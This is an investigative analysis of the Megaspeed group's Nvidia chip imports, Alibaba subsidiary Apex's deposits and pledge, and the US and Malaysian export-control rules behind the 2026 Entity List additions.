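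*MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the fullest account of MITI's statement, which confirmed that Speedmatrix brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia and needed no permit or licence to do so. But since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or transits high-performance US AI chips from or through Malaysia has needed a MITI permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. Giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967.

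Whether a chip needs a permit depends on when it leaves Malaysia. A server that Speedmatrix imported in 2024 and sent abroad in September 2025 would have needed one. If the server had left in March 2025, before the requirement applied, the re-export might have broken no Malaysian law as long as the customs declaration was true. It could still have broken US law, but MITI said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and only expects companies to take them into account. Malaysian officials could therefore find that chips went to China and still have no offence to prosecute.

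MITI and the customs department are checking whether any of the chips the companies imported later left the country, and whether those transactions complied with Malaysian law. Imports need no permit, so MITI has no licensing record of what Speedmatrix brought in, and officials will have to compare customs declarations with the servers still in the racks. Megaspeed has commissioned an American law firm to count Nvidia processors, which could help if the company shares the results. By 26 November the Malaysian authorities had published no findings, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026).

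The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the same day that Malaysia was ready to facilitate any formal request to investigate Speedmatrix (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026). His wording suggests that no foreign government had yet made one, although US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024.

MITI took a firmer position after the US listing. On 30 November it urged Malaysian data-centre operators to avoid dealing with all seven listed companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). Speedmatrix rents space from some of these operators.

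## Apex Enterprise Solutions: the Alibaba subsidiary that paid for computing power

Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited (Apex) is the only one of the seven listed companies that appears to be outside the Megaspeed group. It belongs to Alibaba and was a Megaspeed customer that paid far in advance. It also has a creditor's claim on Speedmatrix's equipment. Company filings support its roles as customer and creditor, but the largest sums come from Megaspeed's internal documents, which record what the two sides agreed, not what Apex paid.

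### Owner and address

Apex dates from July 2023, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Its registered address is Lazada One, an office building on Bras Basah Road in Singapore. Alibaba, which owns Apex, leases the building together with Lazada, its South-East Asian online shopping business. Apex's address is therefore linked to its owner, unlike Swiftdata's, which led reporters to an interior designer who had never heard of the company.

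Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, a Cayman Islands company with contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. Many Chinese internet groups have a similar structure because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in parts of the industry. Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou, China, and under the US chip rules a company's headquarters matters more than where it is incorporated.

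The immediate parent's name suggests that Apex belongs to Alibaba's cloud division, the Cloud Intelligence Group, which rents computing power to other businesses. That division would have a use for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, but the ownership chain does not show who used the chips Apex paid for.

Apex seems to exist mainly to buy things for Alibaba. According to the investment firm Culper Research (2026), Apex's filings give its sole purpose as "providing procurement activities". On 31 March 2025, it owed Alibaba US$4.2 billion in loans and had made more than US$4.1 billion in prepayments. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to profit from bad news about the company, but anyone can check these figures against the filings.

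A change in US export rules may explain why Apex, a purchasing company, ended up renting computing power. When Alibaba set up Apex in July 2023, the rules restricted advanced chips mainly by destination, and a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could still buy many of them for use outside China. After the October 2023 rule on companies with Chinese parents, a supplier would have needed a licence to sell Apex an H100 server, even for a building in Johor. Apex signed its first known agreement with Megaspeed three months later. Alibaba may have meant Apex to buy hardware and then changed its plans, though no report has confirmed this.

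### How the arrangement worked

The filings, the accounts and the internal documents together suggest the following sequence:

1. Apex and Megaspeed sign an agreement for computing services, which gives Megaspeed a committed customer.
2. Alibaba lends money to Apex, and Apex pays Megaspeed a large refundable deposit.
3. Megaspeed passes money to its subsidiaries. Speedmatrix buys servers and installs them in rented data-centre space.
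4. Apex rents the capacity, which customers can use over a network, while the servers remain the Megaspeed group's property.
5. Speedmatrix pledges equipment to Apex, so that Apex has something to claim if the group breaks its obligations.

The evidence is weakest for the route the money took from Apex to Speedmatrix. According to Culper, Megaspeed's accounts for the end of 2024 show US$2.9 billion in refundable deposits received and US$2.9 billion due from its subsidiaries. The matching amounts suggest that Megaspeed passed the deposits on almost in full. But the accounts do not name the depositor, and Culper inferred from the pledge and Apex's own accounts that it was Apex.

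A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex's 2024 payment worked as a deposit, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Large deposits are normal in the business of renting out AI chips. Companies that specialise in it, often called neoclouds, tend to wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy hardware, because the chips are expensive and lose value quickly. A neocloud that bought them first and looked for customers later could go bankrupt. The source had an interest in making the payment sound routine, but the description of the industry is accurate.

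Renting also suited Alibaba because US rules did not fully cover it until November 2026, though that does not mean every such rental was lawful.

### The agreement, the prepayment and the pledge of 2024

Apex and Megaspeed signed their service agreement in January 2024, according to Singapore corporate records that Bloomberg cited. Megaspeed was an odd choice of supplier because it was still a small company with almost no revenue. None of the published accounts explains why one of China's largest technology companies chose it.

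On 18 June 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly US$474 million in advance, though it may not have paid the whole amount. The full sum would have been about 14 times Megaspeed's total assets six months earlier, and enough to buy roughly 1,900 H100 servers at the price Speedmatrix agreed with its supplier, Aivres.

Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of the payment, according to customs records that Bloomberg obtained from the data company Big Trade Data. Megaspeed had probably ordered those first chips before the payment, perhaps relying on the January agreement, because large servers usually take weeks or months to arrive. The money may still have paid for them, as Bloomberg's timeline suggests.

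Speedmatrix signed its pledge to Apex on the same day as the prepayment. Cheong and Liang found that it covers specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights, which Apex can claim if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain contractual obligations. Malaysian company law calls this kind of pledge a charge. If the group went bankrupt, the charge would generally let Apex recover money from the pledged assets before ordinary creditors got anything.

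Published accounts differ on what the group pledged. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral, and Culper wrote that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business. The accounts could all be accurate, because large lenders often take security over both a borrower's assets and the shares in the borrower. Bloomberg used Singapore records, which would show a pledge by Megaspeed, while Cheong and Liang cited Malaysian records, which would show a pledge by Speedmatrix. If Apex has both kinds of security, it could respond to a default by taking over Speedmatrix as an operating business or by claiming only the equipment.

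Culper also found that Speedmatrix filed the pledge two months before it began operating. Speedmatrix is unlikely to have owned much equipment then, so the pledge probably covered servers it had yet to buy. That would fit a deal in which Speedmatrix would use Apex's money to buy the servers it had pledged as security.

Apex's right to the equipment was always slightly weaker than an ordinary lender's. Its ultimate parent is in China, so transferring advanced servers to Apex after a default would probably have needed a US licence even before the listing. Apex would have done better to have someone else sell the servers and pass on the proceeds.

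The pledge was still active in Malaysian records on 11 November 2026. The group may still have owed Apex money or services, or perhaps nobody had filed the papers to cancel the pledge.

### The entries from 2024 and 2025

The internal documents that Reuters reviewed repeatedly list Apex as a customer. The table combines the June 2024 prepayment from the corporate records with the entries that The Straits Times listed, but leaves out a project in Indonesia.

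| Transaction | Date | Amount | What it covers | Amount per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | 18 June 2024 | Up to nearly US$474 million | Computing services | |
| Monthly service agreements | Late 2024 | US$14 million to US$16 million each | Computing services | |
| Refundable deposit | March 2025 | US$2.12 billion | 615 modules | US$3.45 million |
| Refundable deposit | March 2025 | US$1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | US$3.45 million |
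| Agreement | Not reported | US$445 million | 2,248 modules | US$198,000 |
| Supplementary agreement | Delivery due by 28 February 2026 | US$1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops | |
| Additional deposits | Not reported | US$110 million | Not reported | |
| Deposit refund | Not reported | US$50 million | Not reported | |

The monthly agreements are the best sign that Apex was using a working service by the end of 2024 and not just reserving future capacity. At a rough market price of US$2 to US$3 per GPU-hour, US$15 million a month would pay for about 7,000 to 10,000 GPUs. One such agreement a month would account for only a small part of Megaspeed's US$294 million in revenue for 2024, so either several ran at once or Megaspeed had other income not among the entries Reuters described.

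The two March 2025 deposits amended a supply agreement that runs until March 2028. Reuters published two articles on the documents on the same day. It called the second entry, for US$1.52 billion, a deposit in the list published in The Straits Times, but an "order" in the main article, which AsiaOne republished. The two entries have almost identical amounts per unit, which suggests that they are the same kind of transaction and that "deposit" is the better word.

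These deposits were large compared with the cost of the equipment. Speedmatrix agreed in July 2025 to pay US$3.23 million for each GB300 rack, or about US$3.8 million with the extra components. A deposit of US$3.45 million would cover the full price of the rack alone, or about 90% of the price with components. The March entries may refer to an earlier and slightly cheaper Blackwell model, so the deposit could have covered everything. Megaspeed would have needed very little money of its own, which would help explain how a company with about US$10 million in equity at the end of 2023 could order billions of dollars of hardware.

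The US$1.1 billion supplement looks more like rent. Its 44,820 petaflops match the 249 GB300 racks that Speedmatrix ordered, which contain about 17,900 GPUs. If Apex was to use them from the delivery deadline until March 2028, it would pay about US$3.40 per GPU per hour, a believable price for chips of that generation. Two years of space and electricity could use up most of the money left after paying for the hardware. Megaspeed would then profit mainly by keeping the racks and renting them out again after 2028. This assumes that the supplement ends when the main agreement does, which Reuters did not report.

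It is also unclear how much of the capacity Apex received. Culper's trade records show that Speedmatrix imported US$4.0 billion of goods from Aivres between December 2024 and January 2026. The Aivres orders that Reuters listed total only about US$2.5 billion, so Speedmatrix must have bought at least US$1.5 billion more from Aivres. That is enough for about 400 GB300 racks with components, and some of that equipment may have gone towards the systems in the March 2025 entries. The import records suggest that Megaspeed carried out a good part of its plans, but they do not show which machines Apex used.

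### The 2,248 modules

The US$445 million agreement matches Speedmatrix's order for 2,248 H200 servers, most likely because Speedmatrix bought them to rent to Apex. This is an inference, because Reuters did not connect the two entries.

A match on 2,248 is much harder to explain by chance than a match on 2,000 would be, since people often order in round numbers. Coincidence is even less likely because Reuters described only a few dozen entries. The supplement and the 249 racks match as well, which strengthens the case. Two such matches suggest that the group regularly bought batches of hardware for particular contracts with Apex.

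Speedmatrix agreed to pay US$547 million for the servers, US$102 million more than the US$445 million value of the Apex agreement. Megaspeed would lose money if US$445 million were all it received for the machines over their useful life. The sum might be a deposit, which would cover about four-fifths of the purchase price, or it might be rent for a limited period. Over one year it works out at about US$2.80 per GPU per hour, close to the market price, but over three years it would be less than US$1. A deposit or one year's rent is more plausible than a three-year contract.

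The published descriptions include no date for either entry, so Speedmatrix may have ordered the servers before Megaspeed found a customer. The exact number makes this less likely, because a neocloud buying without a customer would have little reason to choose 2,248.

### Why the amounts do not add up to a total

Stanciuc reported US$3.6 billion in deposits from the Alibaba unit, the sum of the two March 2025 entries. That figure is right only if the second amendment added 440 systems to the first 615. Amendments often replace earlier terms, and if the second one cut the order from 615 systems to 440, the deposit would be US$1.52 billion. The price per unit is the same in both entries, which is consistent with either reading.

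Adding purchases to customer contracts is a bigger problem because it counts the same machines twice. The 2,248 servers appear once as a US$547 million purchase and, if the inference above is correct, again as a US$445 million agreement with Apex, for a total of US$992 million. The 249 racks likewise add US$940 million in purchases and another US$1.1 billion through the supplement. If the Singapore and Malaysian companies also signed a contract with each other for the same capacity, including that contract would count the machines a third time.

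Deposits create a further difficulty because Megaspeed has to return them. An accountant would record a refundable deposit as a debt, and count it as revenue only if Megaspeed was entitled to keep it as payment for services. Adding the US$50 million refund to the US$110 million in additional deposits would give a misleading total of US$160 million, since the money Megaspeed held would have risen by only US$60 million.

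Before it described the internal documents, Reuters reported that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and "other companies" about US$4.2 billion for computing power in the region. Apex's accounts for 31 March 2025 show prepayments of at least US$4.1 billion, so both figures probably refer to the same money.

This figure fits the documents only under certain assumptions about the March deposits. Megaspeed held US$2.9 billion in deposits at the end of 2024. If all of that came from Apex, and Apex then paid another US$3.64 billion in March, its prepayments would have reached about US$6.5 billion by the end of that month. The accounts show much less, so either at least one of those assumptions is wrong or Megaspeed had already returned or used up much of the earlier deposits.

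The simplest explanation is that the March amendments raised deposits Megaspeed already held from US$2.9 billion to about US$3.6 billion. The remaining roughly US$500 million in Apex's accounts would then have gone to the "other companies" that Reuters mentioned.

Another possible combination is the two March deposits and the June 2024 prepayment, which total US$4.11 billion, almost exactly the amount in Apex's accounts. But that would mean somebody other than Apex supplied about US$2.4 billion of the deposits Megaspeed held at the end of 2024, and it would leave almost nothing for the other companies. The match is probably a coincidence. Apex may also have agreed to the deposits in March and paid them later, in which case they would not appear in the March accounts.

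The reported US$4.2 billion is therefore compatible with the internal documents, but the public evidence does not establish how much of it Megaspeed received.

### Customer or financier

Culper argued that Alibaba had been "secretly" financing Megaspeed through apparent shell companies. "Secretly" goes too far, since Apex's ownership and Speedmatrix's pledge are both in searchable public registers. Apex also does not look like a typical shell, because its address and parent identify it as part of Alibaba. But it does seem to have done little except borrow from Alibaba and pay suppliers in advance, and Megaspeed did not name the depositor in its accounts.

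The argument about financing is stronger. A customer who puts down nearly the whole price of the equipment and takes a pledge over it carries most of the risk that would normally fall on a lender or an owner. Culper noted that the absence of Chinese shareholders, which Nvidia has cited in Megaspeed's defense, does not rule out Chinese money, because a company can get nearly all its cash from someone other than its owners.

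Even so, as far as the records show, Speedmatrix bought and owned the servers and decided where to install them. Apex could claim them only after a default. The evidence fits either an unusually generous customer deposit or a loan that both sides preferred to call a deposit. The contract terms on interest, repayment and control of the servers would help settle which it was, but neither company has published them.

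### Alibaba's response

Alibaba rejected the listing the day after BIS announced it. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026) quoted a spokesperson's emailed statement, which called the addition "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and said Alibaba would "seek all legal avenues to protect our rights and reputation". Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time the US government has put an Alibaba unit on the Entity List, and that it was unclear which findings led to the decision.

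The denial is clear, but it addresses an accusation that BIS did not make. BIS cited only a risk of diversion, which a company can pose without having diverted anything. Liang also quoted BIS as describing the companies as "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests" of the United States. BIS routinely uses that phrase when it adds names to the list, though it sounds like a finding of misconduct.

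In its statement, Alibaba did not deny that Apex paid Megaspeed in advance or rented computing power from it, and did not say who used the chips. A customer that never takes possession of a server has little opportunity to send it anywhere, so the denial could be true even if people in China used the chips remotely. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about the internal documents.

Alibaba can challenge the listing by asking the End-User Review Committee to remove Apex, which would require a unanimous vote. It can also go to court, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the law under which American courts usually review government agencies. Alibaba would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the decision was poorly reasoned.

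Reuters did not mention a lawsuit or a request for removal when it reported on the dispute again on 1 December. Alibaba could have asked for removal privately, since BIS does not normally publish such requests.

In June 2026 Alibaba sued to get off a separate Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba sues US for being linked to Chinese military* (2026).

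Alibaba was also sued over Megaspeed before the listing. The Business Times reported on 20 November that the plaintiffs accuse Alibaba of inflating its share price by understating risks in its annual reports for 2024 to 2026 (*Alibaba sued for allegedly hiding ties to suspected spy Alice Huang*, 2026). Reuters could not verify the alleged links between former Megaspeed head Alice Huang and the Chinese government, which China denies. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could seek Apex's contracts with Megaspeed as evidence.

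## PT Megaspeed International, MSFusion and Megaspeed (Thailand)

Apex's contracts seem to have mostly concerned equipment in Malaysia, where Speedmatrix rented its space. The Megaspeed group also planned smaller projects in Indonesia and Thailand. MSFusion, which belonged to the group in 2024, bought land in Johor for a data centre with about three times the capacity of the group's largest known lease. Each of these plans involved a company that BIS listed, but outsiders know much less about these companies than about Speedmatrix or Apex.

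### PT Megaspeed International and the dispute over its country

BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia in its rule, with the same three addresses as Speedmatrix. According to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026), MITI objected the next day that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were listed under Malaysia. That is not literally true, but MITI evidently meant that only two of the companies are Malaysian.

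*Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MITI described PT Megaspeed as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. MITI said the company is not registered in Malaysia and neither runs a data centre nor rents space in one there. 蕃新聞 gave a similar account based on a report from Nation Thailand, but could not find the original statement on MITI's website. The exact wording is therefore uncertain, although the accounts agree on the substance.

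MITI is almost certainly right about the company's nationality. The "PT" in its name suggests it is Indonesian, and the Malaysian government can check its own company register.

BIS could still be right about the addresses, because a company can use premises outside the country where it was formed. MITI's objection covers registration and data centres, so it does not rule out that PT Megaspeed used Speedmatrix's office in Johor for paperwork or deliveries. Malaysian law requires foreign companies to register before they do business in the country, but receiving post at a sister company's office would probably not count.

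BIS may have found the Malaysian addresses in shipping documents or copied them from Speedmatrix's entry. Copying seems slightly more likely, because all three addresses match and BIS gives no Indonesian address.

Malaysia has a practical reason to dispute even one name. 日本時事新聞 reports that BIS, in its 19 November rule on remote access, threatened countries that overlook evasion of the controls with penalties that could include import restrictions and less favourable treatment under US export rules. The dispute probably matters less to suppliers, who need a licence to deal with PT Megaspeed whichever country it belongs to.

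Liang named "Megaspeed International" as one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. This must mean PT Megaspeed International, because the Singapore company with almost the same name is the parent.

Megaspeed is unlikely to own every share in PT Megaspeed, because Indonesian law generally requires a limited company to have at least two shareholders. Foreign groups often meet the requirement by giving a small stake to a second company of their own. Kai Kang, the director who also appears in the group's other overseas companies, cannot be PT Megaspeed's only officer, because an Indonesian company also needs at least one commissioner to supervise the directors. PT Megaspeed's company profile, which the public can buy from Indonesia's law ministry, should name the other shareholder and the commissioner.

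### The Indonesian loans and the 625 systems

Internal documents that Reuters reviewed refer to loans involving Megaspeed's "Indonesian subsidiary". Reuters did not name the subsidiary, but PT Megaspeed is the obvious candidate given MITI's description. The group could have a second Indonesian company, since one of the seven subsidiaries in its 2024 accounts remains unidentified.

The Straits Times gives no amount, date or lender for the loans, and "involving" could mean that the subsidiary either borrowed or lent. Borrowing is more likely, because Megaspeed was already financing its subsidiaries, which owed it US$2.9 billion at the end of 2024. Indonesian companies have to report foreign loans to the central bank, so it may know the amounts.

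The subsidiary may have needed the money for an Indonesian project of 625 "systems" worth about US$340 million. The Straits Times lists the project among Apex's agreements, so Apex was presumably the customer. No published description of the project names PT Megaspeed, but a local company would normally import the servers and sign for the space, as Speedmatrix did in Malaysia.

The prices show that the 625 systems are different equipment from the 615 modules for which Apex agreed to pay deposits in March 2025. The Indonesian project works out at US$544,000 per system, while the deposits came to US$3.45 million per module.

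Each system in this project is probably a single server with eight GPUs. At US$544,000, it would cost more than twice as much as one of Speedmatrix's H200 servers, but servers from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation sold for roughly US$400,000 to US$500,000 in 2025, and networking equipment could account for the rest. The quantity also fits, because 625 such servers would contain exactly 5,000 GPUs.

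625 racks with 72 GPUs each would also give a round number, 45,000, so the quantity alone does not settle the question. But US$340 million would then be only about US$7,600 per GPU, far too little to buy them. The payment would have to be a small part of the price, whereas Apex's other deposits covered most or all of the hardware's cost.

The US$340 million could also be rent. Over three years, it comes to about US$2.60 per hour for each of the 5,000 GPUs, close to the market price. The servers would draw roughly 9 megawatts excluding cooling, less than a tenth of what the group agreed to lease from YTL DC South. Reuters' published accounts do not name the data centre, which makes it much harder to check whether the servers arrived.

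### MSFusion's change of owner

MSFusion denied any ownership link with Megaspeed about six hours after BIS filed its rule. In The Star's *M'sian firm on US trade blacklist denies equity links with S'porean entity* (2026), the company said it operates independently and without external control. Liang, however, called it a Megaspeed subsidiary.

Company filings explain much of the disagreement. Faisal, citing the Malaysian business newspaper The Edge, reports that Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. By 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings Ltd. MSFusion's denial can therefore be accurate today even though Megaspeed once wholly owned the company.

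Based on the filings, MSFusion was probably one of the seven subsidiaries in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, which leaves only one to identify. Faisal calls Speedmatrix wholly owned as well. If that is right, Megaspeed kept Speedmatrix, which owned the servers, while MSFusion passed to another owner.

It is unclear who owns WFCT because the Cayman Islands does not publish the names of companies' shareholders. The owner could be an unrelated investor, Swiftdata's owners or someone close to Megaspeed's management. MSFusion's claim to be independent would be more credible if the owner were an unrelated investor. If Swiftdata's owners also control WFCT, MSFusion has only moved to a different branch of the same business.

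MSFusion's claim to have no external control is hard to take literally, because a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. The company presumably meant that Megaspeed does not control it. A denial of equity links also does not rule out other connections, such as loans, contracts or shared staff.

MSFusion's unit next door to Speedmatrix in Eko Galleria is weak evidence of a continuing connection, because a company that left the group might have stayed in its old office. w.media's *MSFusion buys US$62.3 million Johor land for data center* (2025) cites unnamed sources who were still calling MSFusion a Megaspeed subsidiary in September 2025. Either the shares had not yet changed hands or the sources had outdated information. MSFusion's filings in Malaysia should give the date of the transfer, which would show whether it came before or after each of Nvidia's decision in June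 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed and MSFusion's agreement that August to buy land.

The change of owner also meant that listing Megaspeed might not have restricted MSFusion, even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force. To be sure of restricting MSFusion, BIS had to list it by name.

### A 300-megawatt site in Johor

MSFusion's only well-documented activity is buying land. On 29 August 2025 it signed a conditional agreement to buy 52.54 acres of freehold land from a subsidiary of Crescendo Corporation, a Malaysian property developer, according to The Star's *Crescendo sells Johor industrial land for RM263.2mil* (2025). The land is in Bandar Cemerlang Industrial Park, in the Kota Tinggi district of Johor. The price was RM263.2 million in cash, then worth about US$62.3 million.

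BIS evidently knew about the site, or at least some connection with the area. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS locates MSFusion in Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Iskandar Puteri and Kota Tinggi.

w.media reported that Tenaga Nasional, Malaysia's national electricity company, had allocated 300 megawatts to the planned data centre. If cooling and other overheads took a fifth of that, the rest could run about 1,800 GB300 racks, which contain roughly 128,000 GPUs. That is almost as many chips as the 136,000 Megaspeed had reportedly imported by November 2025.

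The site's water allocation is small by comparison, at 1.06 million litres a day. A 300-megawatt data centre cooled mainly by evaporating water could easily need ten times as much. The low figure would fit a design that pumps the same liquid round a closed circuit, though the allocation may have covered only the first phase. *MSFusion Sdn Bhd*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, says Megaspeed planned three liquid-cooled data centres in Asia.

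w.media wrote that the land already had its electricity allocation, while Data Center Map describes the project as depending on MSFusion securing both the 300 megawatts and planning approval. Both accounts could be right if Tenaga had reserved the power for the site but still had to confirm it for the new owner.

MSFusion paid late for the land. Crescendo announced on 27 August 2026 that RM225.91 million (about US$55 million) was overdue, excluding interest. Most of this was the balance of the purchase price. Crescendo received the balance on 9 September, with interest up to 26 August, according to EdgeProp.my's *Crescendo receives balance payment for RM263m Johor data centre land sale* (2026). BIS listed MSFusion less than eleven weeks later.

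Buyers under a conditional agreement normally owe the balance only after the parties have met or waived the conditions, so the main approvals had probably been granted by August 2026. The source of the money is unclear. The full price was less than 2 percent of the US$4.0 billion in goods that Speedmatrix reportedly imported from Aivres, and the Megaspeed group could probably have afforded it in 2025. By September 2026 the money might instead have come from WFCT or a lender. If it came from Megaspeed, MSFusion's claim to be independent would look much weaker.

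Construction had probably not got far when BIS acted, because MSFusion had only just finished paying. Baxtel's directory entry, *MSFusion Johor Campus*, lists the site as both "planned" and "under construction" and names Megaspeed as the operator. Data Center Map lists it only as planned. Such directories often rely on old announcements, and neither entry mentions the change of owner, so they are weak evidence of Megaspeed's role today.

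The land may be worth more than MSFusion paid. Baxtel also reports that Digital Edge, an Asian data-centre company, agreed to pay RM346.5 million for 50 acres in the same industrial park. That is about RM159 per square foot, compared with the RM115 that MSFusion paid. If MSFusion cannot get equipment for a data centre, it could probably sell the site at a profit.

No published evidence links MSFusion to a particular Nvidia server or chip, and its undeveloped site contains no hardware to divert. BIS may have been concerned about the hardware the finished data centre would hold, since its stated ground includes a risk that companies will become involved in diversion later.

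### Megaspeed (Thailand) and the Bangkok racks

Megaspeed (Thailand) has its registered address in a coworking space in central Bangkok. AFP visited on 24 November and found an office with two desks and little sign of activity, according to The New Indian Express. As with Swiftdata, this proves little, because a company that keeps its servers in another company's data centre can operate from a small office.

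Liang describes Megaspeed (Thailand) as a subsidiary of Megaspeed, and Kang is one of the Thai company's directors. Thai law requires a private company to have at least two shareholders, so Megaspeed probably shares ownership, perhaps with another company in the group.

The alias "7Road International" in the BIS entry may be correct if the Thai company was founded before March 2023, when the Singapore company dropped that name. The group would then have been in Thailand while it was still a gaming business. The founding date in the Thai company register should help show whether the alias is correct.

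In its only reported deal, the company agreed to buy US$22 million of components for 85 racks of servers built around Nvidia's GB200, the predecessor of the GB300. The racks were due at a Bangkok data centre in April 2025. Nvidia did not make the components, which could have been cooling equipment, power supplies, storage or cables. They cost about US$259,000 per rack, less than half what Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for extra components for each GB300 rack.

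The 85 racks themselves would have cost far more, about US$275 million at the US$3.23 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack. If each had the standard 72 GPUs, the project involved 6,120 GPUs, more than the 5,000 that the Indonesian project probably covered.

The Straits Times does not say who was buying the racks. Megaspeed (Thailand) could have ordered them under a separate agreement, or Speedmatrix, the group's usual purchaser, could have bought them. The racks could also have belonged to a customer that had hired Megaspeed to install them. The components show that the Thai company had a part in the project, but not that it ever owned an Nvidia chip.

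The racks were due three months before Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports and a month before BIS announced its plan for extra requirements on chips going to Thailand. As with Speedmatrix's orders, whether the supplier needed a US licence therefore probably depended on who owns Swiftdata.

The project's size should make it possible to check whether it went ahead. Each GB200 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and 85 of them would draw around 10 megawatts. Only a large, modern data centre could house them, and its operator would know whether they had arrived.

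Thai investment records could also help. A foreign-owned company generally needs a licence to sell services such as cloud computing in Thailand, unless it is backed by the Board of Investment, the agency that grants tax breaks to investors. An application to the board would normally describe the project's size and location, but it is unclear whether Megaspeed (Thailand) applied.

The Thai government's position on the listing is also less clear than Malaysia's. Thailand would be well placed to investigate, because its customs records should show whether the 85 racks entered the country and whether they were later exported.

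## What is known about Nvidia chips reaching China

No public record or news report so far shows that any of the six firms sent an Nvidia chip to China. Customs records show that the Megaspeed group brought a very large number of chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, and Nvidia has struggled to account for all of them. Much of the coverage does not clearly distinguish moving chips to China from letting Chinese companies use chips that stay abroad. US law treated the two very differently when the group made its deals.

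### Shipping chips and renting them

Two cases outside the Megaspeed group show the difference between smuggling chips into China and using them abroad. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly trained its models on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centres in South-East Asia. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, apparently chose to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia rather than move them to China, according to The Decoder.

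Shipping advanced AI chips to China has required a US licence since October 2022. The requirement also covers re-exports, so it applies to a server sent on to China after a year in a Johor data centre. Since October 2023, shipping the chips to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries has also required a licence, even if the chips are only going to Malaysia.

Neither restriction generally covered rental. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, reported that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The newspaper explained that this is not necessarily illegal, but can be if a company does it on behalf of a Chinese company. That exception could matter a good deal here. Apex's deposits covered most or all of the price of some equipment, so prosecutors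 could argue that Speedmatrix was really buying for Apex and that suppliers therefore needed a licence.

| Transaction in 2024 or 2025 | Did it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Sending an advanced server from Malaysia to China | Yes |
| Selling one to Apex for use in Malaysia | Yes, because Apex's ultimate parent is headquartered in China |
| Selling one to Speedmatrix for use in Malaysia | Only if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, or the supplier had reason to think the server was meant for a prohibited place or user |
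| Renting Apex computing power in Malaysia | Generally no |

BIS restated the headquarters rule in May 2026, after a year in which some sellers seem to have thought it no longer applied. The confusion began in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to AI chips. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went through the resulting gap. BIS maintained that the headquarters rule had been in place since 2023. Its 2026 guidance did not require data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had.

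Speedmatrix ordered its GB300 racks in July 2025, during that year of confusion. If Speedmatrix's ultimate parent turns out to be Chinese, a supplier could claim to have misunderstood the rule. That would help its defence in a criminal case, because American prosecutors must prove that an exporter broke the rules wilfully. Nvidia would find it harder to argue this, since one of its officials told Reuters that the Commerce Department had informed the company of the requirement by letter.

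### Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia

Bloomberg's analysis of customs records is the best evidence of how much hardware the group received. Crypto News Navigator says the records came from Malaysia and Indonesia. The analysis gives totals of at least US$4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs up to November 2025, or about US$34,000 per GPU. That is a reasonable price if it includes each GPU's share of the server cost, so the two figures are consistent with each other.

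Other published totals mostly repeat Bloomberg's or cover a shorter period. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives US$4.6 billion to US$4.8 billion. The New York Times found a smaller amount, nearly US$2 billion, in records from the trade data company ImportGenius, but it counted purchases by the Malaysian subsidiary and published a month before Bloomberg's period ended. It reported that most of those chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. The branch is presumably Aivres, which has ownership ties to Inspur.

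Of the six firms, Speedmatrix is the main one involved in the Malaysian imports. PT Megaspeed International was probably the importer in Indonesia, although no published account names the company. Apex, Swiftdata, MSFusion and Megaspeed (Thailand) do not appear in any reported import of Nvidia chips.

Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about US$787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips very probably came in the racks that Speedmatrix had ordered from Aivres in July. The 249 racks in that order would hold 17,928 GPUs, so the shipment amounts to 98 percent of the order. The price per chip is almost identical in the order and the customs records, at about US$44,850.

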